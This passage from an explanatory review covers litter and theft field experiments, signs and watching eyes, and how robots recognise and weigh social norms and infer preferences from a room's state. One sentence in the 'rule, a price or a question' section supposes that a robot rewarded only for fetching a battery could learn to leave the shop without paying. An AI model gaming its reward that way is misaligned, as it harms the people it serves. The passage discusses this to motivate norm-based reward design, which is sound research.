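| Groningen (Keizer and colleagues, 2013) | Rubbish bags | 24% | 10% | not reported | not reported |
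| Munich (Keuschnigg and Wolbring) | Wrecked bicycles | 19.3% | 11.9% | 13.3% | 20.4% |
| Seattle (Lanfear) | Litter and graffiti | 10.0% | 6.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

In every city, disorder reduced posting by more than a third, possibly because people overlook a letter among rubbish or mistake it for litter. To avoid this, the Groningen team used bags instead of loose litter and placed them so that anyone who looked at them would see the envelope too. Lanfear argues that if people had overlooked the letter, theft should have fallen as well. But the Seattle data include only 47 thefts, too few to rule out a fall of a third.

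The drop in helping is the most consistent cross-norm effect in this research. Graffiti and stray shopping carts probably also lead to some extra littering, though much less than the first experiments suggested. It remains doubtful whether disorder makes people more willing to steal, and researchers can't ethically test by experiment whether it leads to violent crime.

However, less helping can lead to more theft even if nobody becomes less honest. Of the people in Seattle who picked up the letter, 14 per cent kept it in the orderly condition and 22 per cent in the disorderly one. Lanfear warns that a researcher who looked only at these people would wrongly conclude that disorder had made people more inclined to steal. But a letter that lies on the pavement until somebody takes it is still more likely to be stolen where there is litter and graffiti, because fewer people post it before a thief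 comes along.

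## What signs, markings and pictures of eyes do

People put up signs, paint lines and hang posters to change what others do, whereas litter and graffiti affect people whether or not anyone intended them to. These deliberate attempts can fail or have the opposite effect. For example, if a shopkeeper puts up a sign forbidding littering where the pavement is already dirty, passers-by will see the rule together with evidence that people break it.

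### Prohibition signs in dirty places

Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2011), in *The reversal effect of prohibition signs*, expected the shopkeeper's sign to make people litter more and break other norms more often. The sign makes people think about the norm against littering, but it also makes them notice the litter, which shows that others ignore the norm. The researchers argued that this would weaken people's wish to behave appropriately.

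The researchers ran two experiments using the same method as in their 2008 alley experiment in Groningen, counting how many cyclists littered a flyer left on their handlebars. In the first, they scattered cans, bags and wrappers in the alley and put up a round red sign against littering. In the second, they sprayed the walls with graffiti and put up a similar sign against graffiti, but still counted littered flyers.

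| Alley | Littered without a sign | Littered with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (anti-litter sign) | 47% | 39% |
| Littered (anti-litter sign) | 61% | 70% |
| Clean (anti-graffiti sign) | 47% | 32% |
| Graffiti (anti-graffiti sign) | 63% | 72% |

In the dirty alley, littering was about nine percentage points higher with either sign present. Both results are fragile. The team first observed about 75 people per group, found no significant difference, and then roughly doubled the group sizes. The p-values were then 0.045 and 0.046 on one-tailed tests, which ignore the possibility that the signs reduced littering. The more usual two-tailed tests would have given about 0.09. Checking the results halfway also raises the chance of a false positive from 5 to about 8 per cent.

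In the clean alley, the sign against graffiti reduced littering by 15 points, while the sign against littering reduced it by only 8, which was not significant. If signs work by drawing attention to a norm, the sign against littering should have reduced littering at least as much as the sign against graffiti did.

The second paper may also repeat some of the first paper's evidence, because some of the cyclists may be the same. Of the first 77 people who saw the anti-graffiti sign in each condition, 32 per cent littered beside clean walls and 69 per cent beside graffiti. In the 2008 experiment, which also had 77 people per group, the figures were 33 and 69 per cent.

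In *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, Wicherts and Bakker extended their criticism of the Groningen research to the sign experiments. They also cited a very similar study that did not support the idea that prohibition signs worsen the effects of visible violations.

Reiter and Samuel (1980), in *Littering as a Function of Prior Litter*, varied litter and signs on six levels of a city parking garage. One sign threatened a $10 fine and another read "Pitch In". Signs reduced littering overall, and the friendly wording did no better than the threat. Reiter and Samuel had expected the threat to work less well, because people sometimes resist when they feel their freedom is being restricted. The overall reduction gives the shopkeeper little reason to take her sign down, though it doesn't rule out a small increase on the dirty levels. The effect of the signs also varied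 with the day of observation, which Reiter and Samuel attributed to drivers having seen the signs before.

Signs may well do less good in dirty places than in clean ones. The evidence that they do harm there is weak.

### Stolen wood in Arizona

People can also learn from a sign's wording that others break the rule. Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona were stealing more than a ton of fossilised wood a month, and prominent signs told newcomers about the thefts. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that these signs made stealing look normal.

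Over five weekends, the researchers placed 20 pieces of wood along each of three paths, put a sign at the start of each path, and counted the missing pieces two hours later. The wood came from the park's "conscience pile" of pieces that remorseful thieves had mailed back. The researchers rotated four signs among the paths, and 2,655 visitors passed them.

| Message on the sign | Picture | Pieces stolen |
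|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | A visitor stealing wood, with a red prohibition symbol over his hand | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | A visitor photographing wood | 5.33% |
| Many past visitors have removed wood | Three visitors taking wood | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | Three visitors admiring and photographing wood | 5.00% |

The first two messages convey an injunctive norm and the last two a descriptive norm. Cialdini and colleagues expected the negative wording to attract more attention, and so to reduce theft when the sign conveyed disapproval and increase it when the sign conveyed that theft was common. The results followed this pattern, but the difference between the two descriptive messages could easily be due to chance.

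The percentages correspond to only 5, 16, 19 and 15 missing pieces. They also count pieces rather than people, so one family could have taken several. The pictures changed along with the words, and the red symbol may have caused some of the difference. There was no condition without a sign, so the experiment can't show that the message about past thefts made visitors steal more than they would have anyway, but it does show that this message worked much worse than a plain request not to take the wood.

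The third and fourth messages could both be true of the same park, since a small minority of a large number of visitors is still many people. Whoever writes a sign chooses which fact to display, so an observer should not judge how common theft is from the sign alone.

A prohibition did best in a park where people often broke the rule, which seems to conflict with the results from Groningen. An important difference is that litter stays visible on the ground, while a stolen piece of wood leaves nothing behind, so visitors who read the request not to take wood saw no evidence that others had ignored it.

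### Posters in Vienna's waste areas

Gangl, Walter and Van Lange (2022), in *Implicit reminders of reputation and nature reduce littering more than explicit information*, tested posters in 440 waste areas serving about 71,000 residents of Vienna's public housing. Tenants see the same waste area every week, whereas most visitors to a national park pass a sign once. The researchers randomly assigned each area one of four posters or none. The posters showed a pair of eyes, a river landscape, a slogan about saving up to €170 a year, or drawings of correct waste disposal next to the results of incorrect disposal.

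City staff photographed the floors before the posters went up, one or two days afterwards, and after seven weeks. They kept the posters out of the pictures so that the two people rating the dirt would not know which poster hung there. The 2022 paper reports more litter with the drawings than with no poster, and a 4.7 per cent reduction over time with the eyes and the landscape.

An earlier German report on the same trial is less encouraging. In *Mehr Sauberkeit im Gemeindebau*, Gangl, Grosch and Walter (2021) left out the areas that were spotless from the start and counted how many of the others became cleaner. After a day or two, 47 per cent had improved with the eyes and 37 per cent without a poster. After seven weeks, the eyes no longer made a clear difference, and 31 per cent had improved with the drawings, compared with 41 per cent without a poster. Neither the early benefit of the eyes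 nor the later harm from the drawings held up under every method of analysis in the report. The areas that received the eyes and the landscape were also somewhat dirtier to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

Gangl and colleagues suggest that residents found the explicit posters patronising. That is possible, but the drawings also showed a mess left by careless neighbours, which may have reminded people that others break the rule, as the message about past thefts did in Arizona. Tenants already know where rubbish goes, so they learn little from a poster that explains it.

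A second trial tested the landscape alone. Gangl, Seifert and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Posters Enhance Subjective but not Objective Cleanness in Public Housing*, compared 90 waste areas with nature posters and 92 without. On a scale from 1 (totally clean) to 7 (totally dirty), the floors scored 2.67 with posters and 2.61 without after one month, and the two groups still didn't differ reliably after three or thirteen months. According to the paper, the eyes and the landscape had done better in the first trial than the explicit posters but no better than no poster. Little evidence now supports the claim that these pictures reduce litter.

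Residents of the buildings with nature posters did rate their waste areas as cleaner, by about 0.7 points on the same scale, though only indoors. This result is hard to interpret because the fitters used the wrong glue and many posters fell down within hours. The researchers excluded 215 residents whose posters were missing, and posters may have stayed up longest in the best-kept areas, which would bias the comparison. Of the 109 residents left in the poster group, only 25 said they had noticed a nature poster when asked directly.

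### Pictures of eyes

The idea for the eyes on the Vienna poster came from well-known research. People usually behave better when others can see them, and some psychologists have proposed that a picture of eyes has a similar effect. In the experiment that made this proposal famous, Daniel Nettle and his colleagues hung pictures of either eyes or flowers above an honesty box for coffee money. People paid substantially more when the picture showed eyes. *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social* lists later field experiments in which pictures of eyes led people to give more to charity, leave less litter on cafeteria tables and steal fewer bicycles.

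Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have found different results for different kinds of behaviour. *The Psychologist* describes two on generosity, neither of which found an effect. One combined 26 experiments and tested whether eyes increased the average amount people gave. The other combined 27 experiments, with nearly 20,000 participants, and tested whether eyes affected whether people gave anything at all. By contrast, *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* (2019) combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent.

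These findings are compatible if pictures of eyes discourage bad behaviour without making people kinder. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) objects to books that cite the coffee experiment as discredited by the replication crisis, and argues that the work on generosity left out field studies like his. Much of that work used economic games in which people divide money in a laboratory, which is very different from pouring a coffee alone in a staff room.

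One failed replication partly supports his point. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, 355 participants divided money while seeing eyes, seeing no eyes, or choosing in public. The eyes made no difference, but neither did choosing in public, even though people who did so felt more observed. The game is therefore a poor test of pictured eyes, since even real observation didn't change how people played.

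The 35 per cent reduction still needs confirmation. The experiments behind it averaged only about 136 people each, so it may be exaggerated, as the first Groningen results probably were. The Vienna trial, a much larger field test, found at best a brief effect on litter. *Reputation reminders*, a 2023 review, concludes that eyes need to be shown only briefly, in uncrowded places, and where the desired behaviour requires little sacrifice. If that is right, a permanent poster is a bad way to use them. The Vienna researchers dropped the eyes from their second trial after learning that the pictures had scared children.

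A picture of eyes also carries very little information about a norm. It may remind a coffee drinker that others care whether she pays, but she must already know that she should. A robot doesn't have a reputation to worry about in the way she does, so this research gives no reason to expect pictures of eyes to affect its behaviour.

### Lines on the floor and bins

Many markings work without words or pictures. A line painted two metres from a pharmacy counter shows customers where to wait, and the stripes of a pedestrian crossing show pedestrians where they may expect drivers to stop. Neither marking physically stops anyone, and neither conveys the whole norm. The pharmacy line doesn't show who is next, so customers have to keep track of who arrived before them. The stripes also mean different things to different people, since they give pedestrians a right and drivers a duty.

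Other people's behaviour can weaken a signal that everyone understands. In Keuschnigg and Wolbring's Munich experiment, all pedestrians could see the red light equally well, but they crossed against it far more often when others did so in front of them.

A bin, unlike a painted line, makes the desired behaviour easier as well as indicating it. In the largest study in *Field Experiments in Litter Control*, four observers watched 272 people in Philadelphia, of whom 91 littered. The presence of bins had the largest effect on littering, ahead of the cleanliness of the area.

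Bin capacity matters too. Gangl and colleagues found that waste areas in Vienna with more than the median bin volume per resident, 35 litres, had cleaner floors than the rest (1.92 against 2.22 on the seven-point scale). Floors were also dirtier where the paper bin was full, as it was in 15 per cent of the areas. These are correlations, and careless tenants may both overfill bins and drop things. But one of the posters showed residents how to sort and fold cardboard, and even a willing resident can't follow it properly when the paper bin is full.

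### What a robot has to settle after reading a sign

Suppose a robot carrying laundry through a hotel finds a sheet of paper on the lift door with the words "Please do not use". Vision-language models can usually read a clear notice like this. In the notation of Tomic and colleagues, the text supplies "must not" and the action "use". It does not specify the role, so the robot must work out who the notice is for, as well as which object it refers to.

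Whether a notice applies to a robot depends largely on why somebody put it up. If a notice says not to use a lift because the lift is broken, it applies to everyone, including robots. If the manager wants guests to take another lift so that staff can move furniture, the hotel's laundry robot may be meant to use this one. Human staff often know the reason, or can guess it from a toolbox on the floor. A mowing robot should evidently not obey a "Keep off the grass" sign, because the owner who put it up also sent the robot to mow. "Staff only" is harder to interpret, since it depends on whether the owner counts a cleaning robot as staff, and a visiting delivery robot might have a different status from the hotel's own robots.

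The robot also has to judge who posted the notice and whether that person had the authority to do so. An engraved plate screwed to the wall probably came from the owner, while anybody can tape up a sheet of paper. Yet people often write genuine warnings, such as "Wet paint", by hand in a hurry, so a robot that trusted only engraved plates would miss them. Misleading signs can misdirect robots, which is one reason not to treat every text as a command. The robot should also consider the likely harm from a mistake. Wrongly obeying the notice on the lift would make the towels late, but wrongly obeying a notice to enter a guest's room could do more harm.

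It can also be unclear where and when a sign applies. A crossed-out telephone at the entrance to a library probably applies to the whole building, while the same symbol on one table may apply only to that table. A notice that bans deliveries from Monday to Friday may or may not apply on a public holiday, and the robot would need a calendar to know that the day is a holiday.

Signs also sometimes stay in place after the rule they announce has lapsed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many shops stuck footprints on the floor to keep customers apart, and some left them there long after they stopped enforcing the distance. A robot could observe that customers now stand closer together, but this shows only the descriptive norm. In Groningen, bicycles were locked to a fence beside a police notice forbidding it, although the police had not withdrawn the ban. A robot can't tell from people's behaviour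 alone whether a rule has lapsed or many people are breaking it, so it would do better to ask someone who works in the shop.

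## What an embodied planner has to perceive and represent

A robot at a closed bedroom door must infer that a guest should not walk in, because it has no written rule to interpret, such as "Please do not use" taped to a lift door. To do this, it needs certain facts about the scene and a stored set of norms that it can retrieve using those facts.

### What the robot needs to know at the door

An object detector is a program that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. In the friend's hallway, it might find four doors, a rug and a coat stand, but a planner needs more information than that to decide whether to open a door.

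A robot at a closed door needs to know what kind of room is behind it. Its object detector can't find a bed that is out of sight, so the robot has to infer that the room is a bedroom from the layout of the house, or remember that somebody mentioned it. Even visible objects may not identify the setting, since a detector would list people, chairs and a table in both a crowded living room and a crowded office. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) compares these two settings. In the living room, people are probably socialising and a robot may offer them food, while in the office they are probably in a meeting.

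The robot is a guest here and a cleaner at home, but the image doesn't show its role either. It is also hard to predict which norms apply when a role and an activity are combined. Ziems and colleagues note that a waiter may drink soda and that people may usually drink soda while working, but a waiter may not drink it while working.

An object's state matters as much as its name. A detector gives open and closed doors the same name unless its makers trained it to distinguish them. A robot can see that a door is closed, but it often can't see whether an object is in use. A still washing machine may have finished or may be about to spin, and a jacket over a chair may mean that its owner will be back in a minute or that he forgot it last week. To tell, the robot would have to watch for a while or remember what it saw earlier.

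Ownership depends on what people have bought, given and agreed, and an object's appearance reveals little about it. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated household robots on requests such as "Bring my cup" when the house contains several similar cups and only the blue-striped one belongs to the speaker. In another example, someone buys a blue umbrella just like a housemate's, and the housemate picks up the wrong one. A detector would correctly label both objects as umbrellas without identifying their owners.

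A detector also reports where things are, but the planner has to work out which spatial relations matter to people. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) points out that a robot can pass politely between two people only if it knows whether they are in conversation. The distance between them may not show this, since two friends talking may stand as far apart as two strangers waiting for a lift.

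Some norms depend on a procedure already under way. In a pharmacy, the robot may detect five customers but not the order in which they arrived, so it has to ask who is last. At the bedroom door, if the friend has just said "Wait, I'll look", the robot should stay where it is even if the door is open.

Finally, some relevant facts aren't in the image, such as who shut the door and why. Two housemates may have hidden a present for a third in the bedroom, and the robot would spoil the surprise by describing what it saw there. *RobotValues* (2026) therefore pairs each of its 8,707 household images with written context, such as the history of the task and the state of the robot. For each image, a robot must choose between actions that favour different human values.

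### A norm with conditions attached

Once the robot has these facts, it needs a way to get from them to a norm. NormBank, a collection by Ziems and colleagues, stores each norm as a setting, a behaviour, a label ("expected", "okay" or "unexpected") and a list of constraints that must hold for the label to apply.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Setting | Limousine |
| Behaviour | Smoke a cigar |
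| Label | Okay |
| Constraints on the smoker | Is an adult |
| Constraints on the other person | Is older than a grade-school child; isn't bothered by smoke |
| Constraint on the setting | The limousine's rules don't forbid smoking |

A robot can retrieve this entry when it recognises a limousine, then check the constraints one by one. If a small child gets in, the entry no longer applies, even though nothing else has changed. The robot also has to find out whether each constraint is met. It can estimate ages from an image, but it may not learn that a passenger dislikes smoke until he coughs, and the rules may be in a rental contract.

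Norms in NormBank have 2.63 constraints on average, and most of these concern people's roles and attributes. Even a robot that recognised every setting perfectly would lack much of the information it needs to select an entry. Nobody can write an entry for every combination, so Ziems and colleagues trained language models to predict the label for unseen pairs of settings and behaviours. The best model chose the correct one of the three labels 75 per cent of the time.

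The labels cause a problem for a planner because they mix descriptive and injunctive norms. "Expected" covers both what people are obliged to do and what they will very probably do, and "unexpected" covers both what is forbidden and what is merely very rare. Doing a handstand in a friend's hallway and walking into his bedroom could both be "unexpected", but only walking into the bedroom would need his permission.

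### A robot buys a battery

Tomic and colleagues keep the norms separate from the particular place. They define an institution as a set of roles, acts, artefacts (objects that have a function in the institution) and norms that connect them:

*I* = ⟨*Arts*, *Roles*, *Acts*, *Norms*⟩.

Their main example is a shop where Nao, a small humanoid robot, buys a battery from a woman called Sally. Grounding is the mapping that made two trees into goalposts for the children in the meadow. In the shop, the grounding is as follows.

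| In the institution | In the actual shop |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Nao |
| Seller | Sally |
| Pay; give goods | The behaviour "give" |
| Receive payment; receive goods | The behaviour "take" |
| Form of payment | Cash |
| Goods | Battery |

The norms require exactly one buyer and one seller. The buyer must pay and then receive the goods, the seller must receive the payment and hand over the goods, and each act must involve the right kind of object.

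A program first checks whether the mapping is workable. Nao can be the buyer only if it can physically hand over cash and take a battery. The program then checks a sequence of events against every norm. In one sequence, which passes, Nao holds out cash, Sally takes it, and Sally gives Nao the battery. The other sequence fails because Sally takes the cash and then hands it back. The norm *use*(Seller, GiveGoods, Goods) requires that whatever the seller gives counts as goods, and in this shop only the battery does.

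By the same definition, Sally would break the norm if she gave Nao its change. The designers could add a separate behaviour for giving change, but they would have to think of it beforehand, and shops have many such details.

The mapping makes the norms reusable. If the shop hires a new assistant or starts to accept cards, only the mapping has to change. Tomic and colleagues also wrote norms for a chasing game and had two robots play it, then replaced one robot with a child by changing the mapping.

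The researchers wrote these mappings themselves, but a robot in a stranger's hallway has to work out its own. Tomic and colleagues describe this as a separate task, recognition, and focus on checking norms once the mapping is known. They also leave open what happens when institutions overlap, as when children playing a game at school must also follow the school's rules.

Cranefield and Dignum (2019), in *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems*, deal more directly with what should activate a norm. They describe a recurring activity by its roles, objects and places, its usual sequence of goals, its norms, and the conditions that start and end it. In their example, a care robot's morning coffee routine with a disabled man starts at eight and ends when the coffee is finished and the newspaper read. Like Barker's behaviour settings, this ties norms to a time as well as a place, so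 a robot could store different norms for a library reading room on chess evenings.

### Learning norms from pictures and questions

Writing norms by hand is slow, so other researchers tried to have machines learn them from people. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library and a jogging path. Participants had a minute per picture to type what one may do, may not do, or should do there. Of those who listed permitted actions for the library, 84 per cent mentioned reading. Of the seven most common permitted actions for each of eight scenes, 56 in all, only five appeared for more than one scene.

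Norms looked much less specific to a place in a second experiment than in the first. The team showed 360 people the same pictures with a list of actions to judge, half of them taken from the lists for other scenes. People accepted 97 per cent of the actions that belonged to the scene, but also 66 per cent of those from elsewhere. For example, few people list walking as something one may do in a library, but nearly everyone accepts it when asked. The first experiment therefore measured mainly what a place brings to mind, and a robot that treated everything off the list as forbidden would avoid many actions that people accept.

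*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle) represents how sure a machine is about each norm with an interval [α, β] between 0 and 1. The lower number is the support for the norm, and the upper number is 1 minus the support against it. An agent that knows nothing about a norm starts at [0, 1]. With each new answer, it replaces each end with a weighted average of the old value and the new evidence.

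Suppose the old value gets a weight of 0.9 and a new answer 0.1. If the first person says that talking is allowed in the library, the interval becomes [0.1, 1]. If the next person says it isn't, the interval becomes [0.09, 0.9]. The interval narrows with every answer, whether or not people agree. A narrow interval around 0.5 therefore means that many people have answered and disagree, while a wide one means that the agent has asked few people.

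Sarathy and colleagues then simulated two agents that moved from a library into a boardroom and received the same human judgements on the way. One always knew which room it was in, while the other was unsure near the threshold. In the survey, 42 per cent of people had said that talking was allowed in the library, and everyone had said it was allowed in the boardroom. The first agent ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library. The second ended with [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but excludes the correct figure of 0.42. Because it was unsure which room it was in, it had counted some of the boardroom evidence towards the library.

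Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used these intervals on a real robot. They steered Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, through ten places on a university campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each stop Pepper turned its head to film the room, then either named the kind of place or declared it new. It was right about four of the five places that were new kinds and four of the five that were familiar kinds. An experimenter typed in the correct name, and Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its six actions were allowed there. The actions included talking loudly, walking and capturing images (labelled "watch").

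The robot Pepper learned that it could talk loudly in a kitchen but not in a library, and that it was not permitted to watch in a bathroom. But it had already filmed the bathroom to identify the room. An agent that has to see a room to know whether it may watch there can't avoid this problem entirely, although it could stop at the door and read the sign first.

In the experiment, a single answer made Pepper completely certain, which defeats the purpose of an interval. The experimenter also based the answers on the earlier surveys. Ayub and Wagner left making the robot act on what it had learned for future work.

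### What vision-language models have replaced

Robots now need little of this equipment to recognise a room. Pepper needed a labelled example of a kitchen before it could recognise another one, whereas current vision-language models are trained on images of many kitchens and on text about what people do in them. Since 2025, developers have increasingly used one such model in place of the separate scene classifier, norm table and planner.

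Kim and colleagues tested models on 750 scored episodes in simulated homes, where the robot can speak, knock, fetch things and hand them over. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5 per cent of the episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0 per cent, while the much older GPT-4o passed 24.3 per cent. Part of that gap has nothing to do with social understanding. GPT-4o often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak, so the residents heard nothing.

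The test supplies many of the facts that are hardest to perceive. The robot receives room names, household rules and each speaker's identity as data, and it can search a memory of the week's earlier conversations for facts such as who owns which cup. The scores are therefore much better evidence of how well models use such facts than of whether they could gather them with a camera in an unfamiliar house.

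Models seem to follow a rule they are given even when it contradicts custom. In eleven episodes set during a Korean family's Lunar New Year, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules, for example by requiring the robot to serve children before their elders. Seven models had passed the original versions 57 times in total, and in 56 of those cases the same model also passed the reversed version. A family can change a robot's behaviour with a sentence, whereas Tomic and colleagues would have had to write a new norm in their notation.

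Using remembered facts to work out what other people know is harder. The best models from six developers had an average pass rate of 87 per cent for applying what the robot had learned about a person, but 66 per cent for keeping track of what each resident knew or believed. A robot may remember that there is a present in the bedroom and still mention it to a housemate who isn't supposed to know about it.

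Small models that could run on the robot itself may do much worse. Karpinski and colleagues tested three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters by showing them pictures of a robot among people and asking how appropriate various actions would be. The best model's answers correlated with human ratings at only 0.22. A network that the team trained on such ratings reached 0.55. The team's main idea was to process the people and the surroundings separately, but this contributed little, since a version that processed the whole image at once reached 0.53.

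Formal norms still have a clear advantage because a program like the one for the shop gives the same result every time and identifies which norm was violated. Developers could use such a program to check a plan written by a vision-language model, if somebody supplies the mapping.

### A rule, a price or a question

A planner can use a norm it has recognised in more than one way. In the shop, Tomic and colleagues treat norms as hard constraints, so no plan that breaks one is acceptable. The later *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) uses the same kind of norm to reward a robot that learns by trial and error. At any moment a norm is fulfilled, violated or neutral, and its state affects the robot's reward. Without this signal, a robot rewarded only for bringing home a battery might learn to leave without paying. The neutral state is useful because a customer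 who has just walked in hasn't paid yet but has done nothing wrong.

Francis and colleagues also treat politeness, comfort and compliance with social norms as goals to weigh against the robot's task, with weights that depend on context. They mention a hospital robot bringing a doctor an emergency drug, for which arriving matters more than being polite. Cranefield and Dignum's care robot illustrates a third possibility, since one of its norms is to ask the man whether he wants coffee before making any.

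Each approach can go wrong, as the closed bedroom door example shows with some invented figures. Suppose the ball is worth 10 points and a robot loses 3 points for asking the friend, because asking interrupts him. One robot never opens the door uninvited. Another may open it uninvited but loses 50 points if it does. A third always asks first, and the friend always says yes.

| Situation | Value of opening the door | Hard constraint | Cost of 50 | Always ask |
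|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ball to fetch | 10 | Stays out: 0 | Stays out: 0 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Twenty toys to collect for a party | 200 | Stays out: 0 | Walks in: 200 − 50 = 150 | 200 − 3 = 197 |
| Someone has fallen in the bedroom and the friend is in the garden | 1,000 now, 300 after asking | Stays out: 0 | Walks in: 1,000 − 50 = 950 | 300 − 3 = 297 |
| A dirty cup behind each of ten doors, every evening | 2 per door | Stays out: 0 | Stays out: 0 | 20 − 30 = −10 |

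The robot with the hard constraint leaves an injured person on the floor. The robot with the penalty for entering helps at once, but it also goes in to collect the toys, although a party gives it no more right to enter than a ball did. Raising the penalty to 500 would stop it from going in for those toys and still let it help in an emergency, but an errand with sixty toys would be worth 600, and the robot would go in again. The robot that always asks does best with the ball and the toys, but it reaches the injured person late and bothers the friend about cups ten times an evening.

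Hard constraints can also contradict each other. If a guest must knock before entering but must make no noise because a baby is asleep, no plan for entering satisfies both norms, so the planner returns nothing. If breaking each norm carried a penalty instead, the planner would choose the lesser offence, perhaps a very soft knock.

People don't treat all norms as equally strict. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people consistently ranked "frowned upon" as weaker disapproval than "unacceptable", and "unacceptable" as weaker than "forbidden". A planner could follow this by penalising frowned-upon actions and ruling out forbidden ones except in listed emergencies. Its builders would then have to decide how strict each norm is, and families probably differ in how strictly they treat norms about bedroom doors.

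Sarathy and colleagues' intervals could help a robot decide when to ask. If the interval is wide, the robot has little information and a question is worth the interruption. If it is narrow and near 0.5, people disagree, so another bystander's opinion won't help much and the robot should ask whoever is in charge of the place. The robot should also store the answer, so that a friend who has told it that it may always collect cups doesn't have to repeat this the next evening.

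Current models are fairly good at asking for clarification when an instruction is unclear. In Kim and colleagues' test, the best models passed about 88 per cent of the episodes in which the robot had to choose between acting, waiting and asking a question. They were less reliable about getting help. In the safety episodes, the robot's most common failure was trying to handle an emergency beyond its abilities without seeking help from a responsible adult in the house. A robot that opens the bedroom door after hearing a fall should therefore also call the friend.

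### Whether a norm for people applies to a robot

Tomic and colleagues designed their institutions so that a person or a robot can fill the same role. This seems right for buying a battery, because the seller needs the money whoever the customer is. How other norms apply to a robot depends on their purpose, as with the notice on the lift door. People keep quiet in a library so that others can read, which is a reason for a robot to keep its motors quiet even if it never speaks. Visitors to some homes take off their shoes to protect the floor, and a robot's wheels may dirty it too. A rule that bathers must undress completely has no equivalent for a machine.

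A robot's job can also change what people expect of it. Francis and colleagues say a delivery robot should arguably keep farther from people than a guide robot, which has to stay close to be useful. They add that some conventions may also apply between robots, for instance to stop one from blocking another.

The most direct evidence comes from the ratings that Karpinski and colleagues used to train their network. People looked at computer-generated pictures of the robot Pepper in a home and several office spaces, and rated nine actions, including vacuuming, carrying warm food and starting a conversation, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). They judged some actions appropriate more often in certain locations than in others, so they evidently expect a robot to take account of where it is. But each picture had only about three ratings, and the raters judged only a robot's actions.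 To find out whether people hold robots to the same norms as other people, researchers would have to ask the same raters about a person doing the same thing in the same room.

The norms for robots and human guests are most likely to differ on privacy. A guest who glances through an open bedroom door remembers an unmade bed and perhaps mentions it to someone, whereas a robot may store a sharp image and send it to a company's server. Some hosts will therefore want stricter limits for a robot, while others will be no more concerned about it than about a vacuum cleaner. The robot can't tell from the hallway what its host would prefer, so it could ask before switching on its camera.

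## Inferring what people want from the state of a room

A robot can infer from the state of a room some of the preferences that its host doesn't think to mention and it doesn't think to ask about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a busy path, people have presumably been walking round it, so a robot should do the same, even if nobody has mentioned the vase.

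People are good at this kind of reasoning. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 Americans plans of a small room with one or more doors, three possible destinations and a pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged where the person who dropped the crumbs had been going and, if there were several doors, which one they had used. A computer model estimated the same things by simulating efficient walks from each door to each destination and keeping those that passed the crumbs. Its estimates correlated at 0.94 with the participants' average judgements and were uncertain in the same cases. The participants knew that the person had walked directly to one destination, which nobody can assume in a real kitchen.

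The vase differs slightly because the evidence is that something didn't happen. According to *What happened here?*, children can also reason from a conspicuous lack of traces.

### Working out the vase by hand

Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. They call the person who has been using the room Alice, and describe what she wants with a reward, a number that is higher for states of the room she likes better:

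*r*(*s*) = θ · *f*(*s*).

Here *f*(*s*) lists features of the state *s*, such as how many vases are broken, and θ gives each feature a weight. If Alice dislikes broken vases, their weight is negative. The robot doesn't know θ and sees only the present state, *s*₀. For any candidate θ, it can calculate how probable that state would be:

*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ *p*(τ | θ),

where the sum runs over every history τ of states and actions that ends in *s*₀. The probability of a history depends on how likely Alice was to choose each action and how likely each action was to have the result it did. The algorithm assumes that she usually picks actions that lead to more reward, but chooses almost at random when the options are about equally good.

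A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the sum does. Suppose people have crossed the room four times since somebody put the vase there. If they don't care about it, each trip has a 50 per cent chance of breaking it. There are then sixteen equally likely sequences of hits and misses, and only one of them, four misses, leaves the vase intact. An intact vase therefore has a probability of 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. If people do care, suppose the probability is 95 per cent. A robot that initially thinks both possibilities equally likely should now believe that they care with probability

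(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.0625) ≈ 0.94.

After a single trip, the same calculation would give only 66 per cent. The result also depends heavily on how easily the vase breaks. If careless people would knock it over on 5 per cent of trips, four trips would raise the robot's belief only from 50 to 54 per cent. If the vase stands in an alcove that nobody passes, its survival is no evidence of what people want.

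The full algorithm has too many possible weights to compare two at a time, so it searches for the θ that makes the observed state most probable:

θ* = argmax ln *p*(*s*₀ | θ).

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, works out which histories could have led to the present state, and adjusts the weights so that Alice would be more likely to act as she does in those histories. It repeats this until further changes no longer help. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the reward for its instructions, using another weight to set how much the instructions count.

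### Vases, trains and apples

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated grid worlds. They compared it with a robot that only followed its instructions and with two that also avoided side effects. One of these two was penalised for any change to the features of the room, and the other for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing, for example by breaking a vase.

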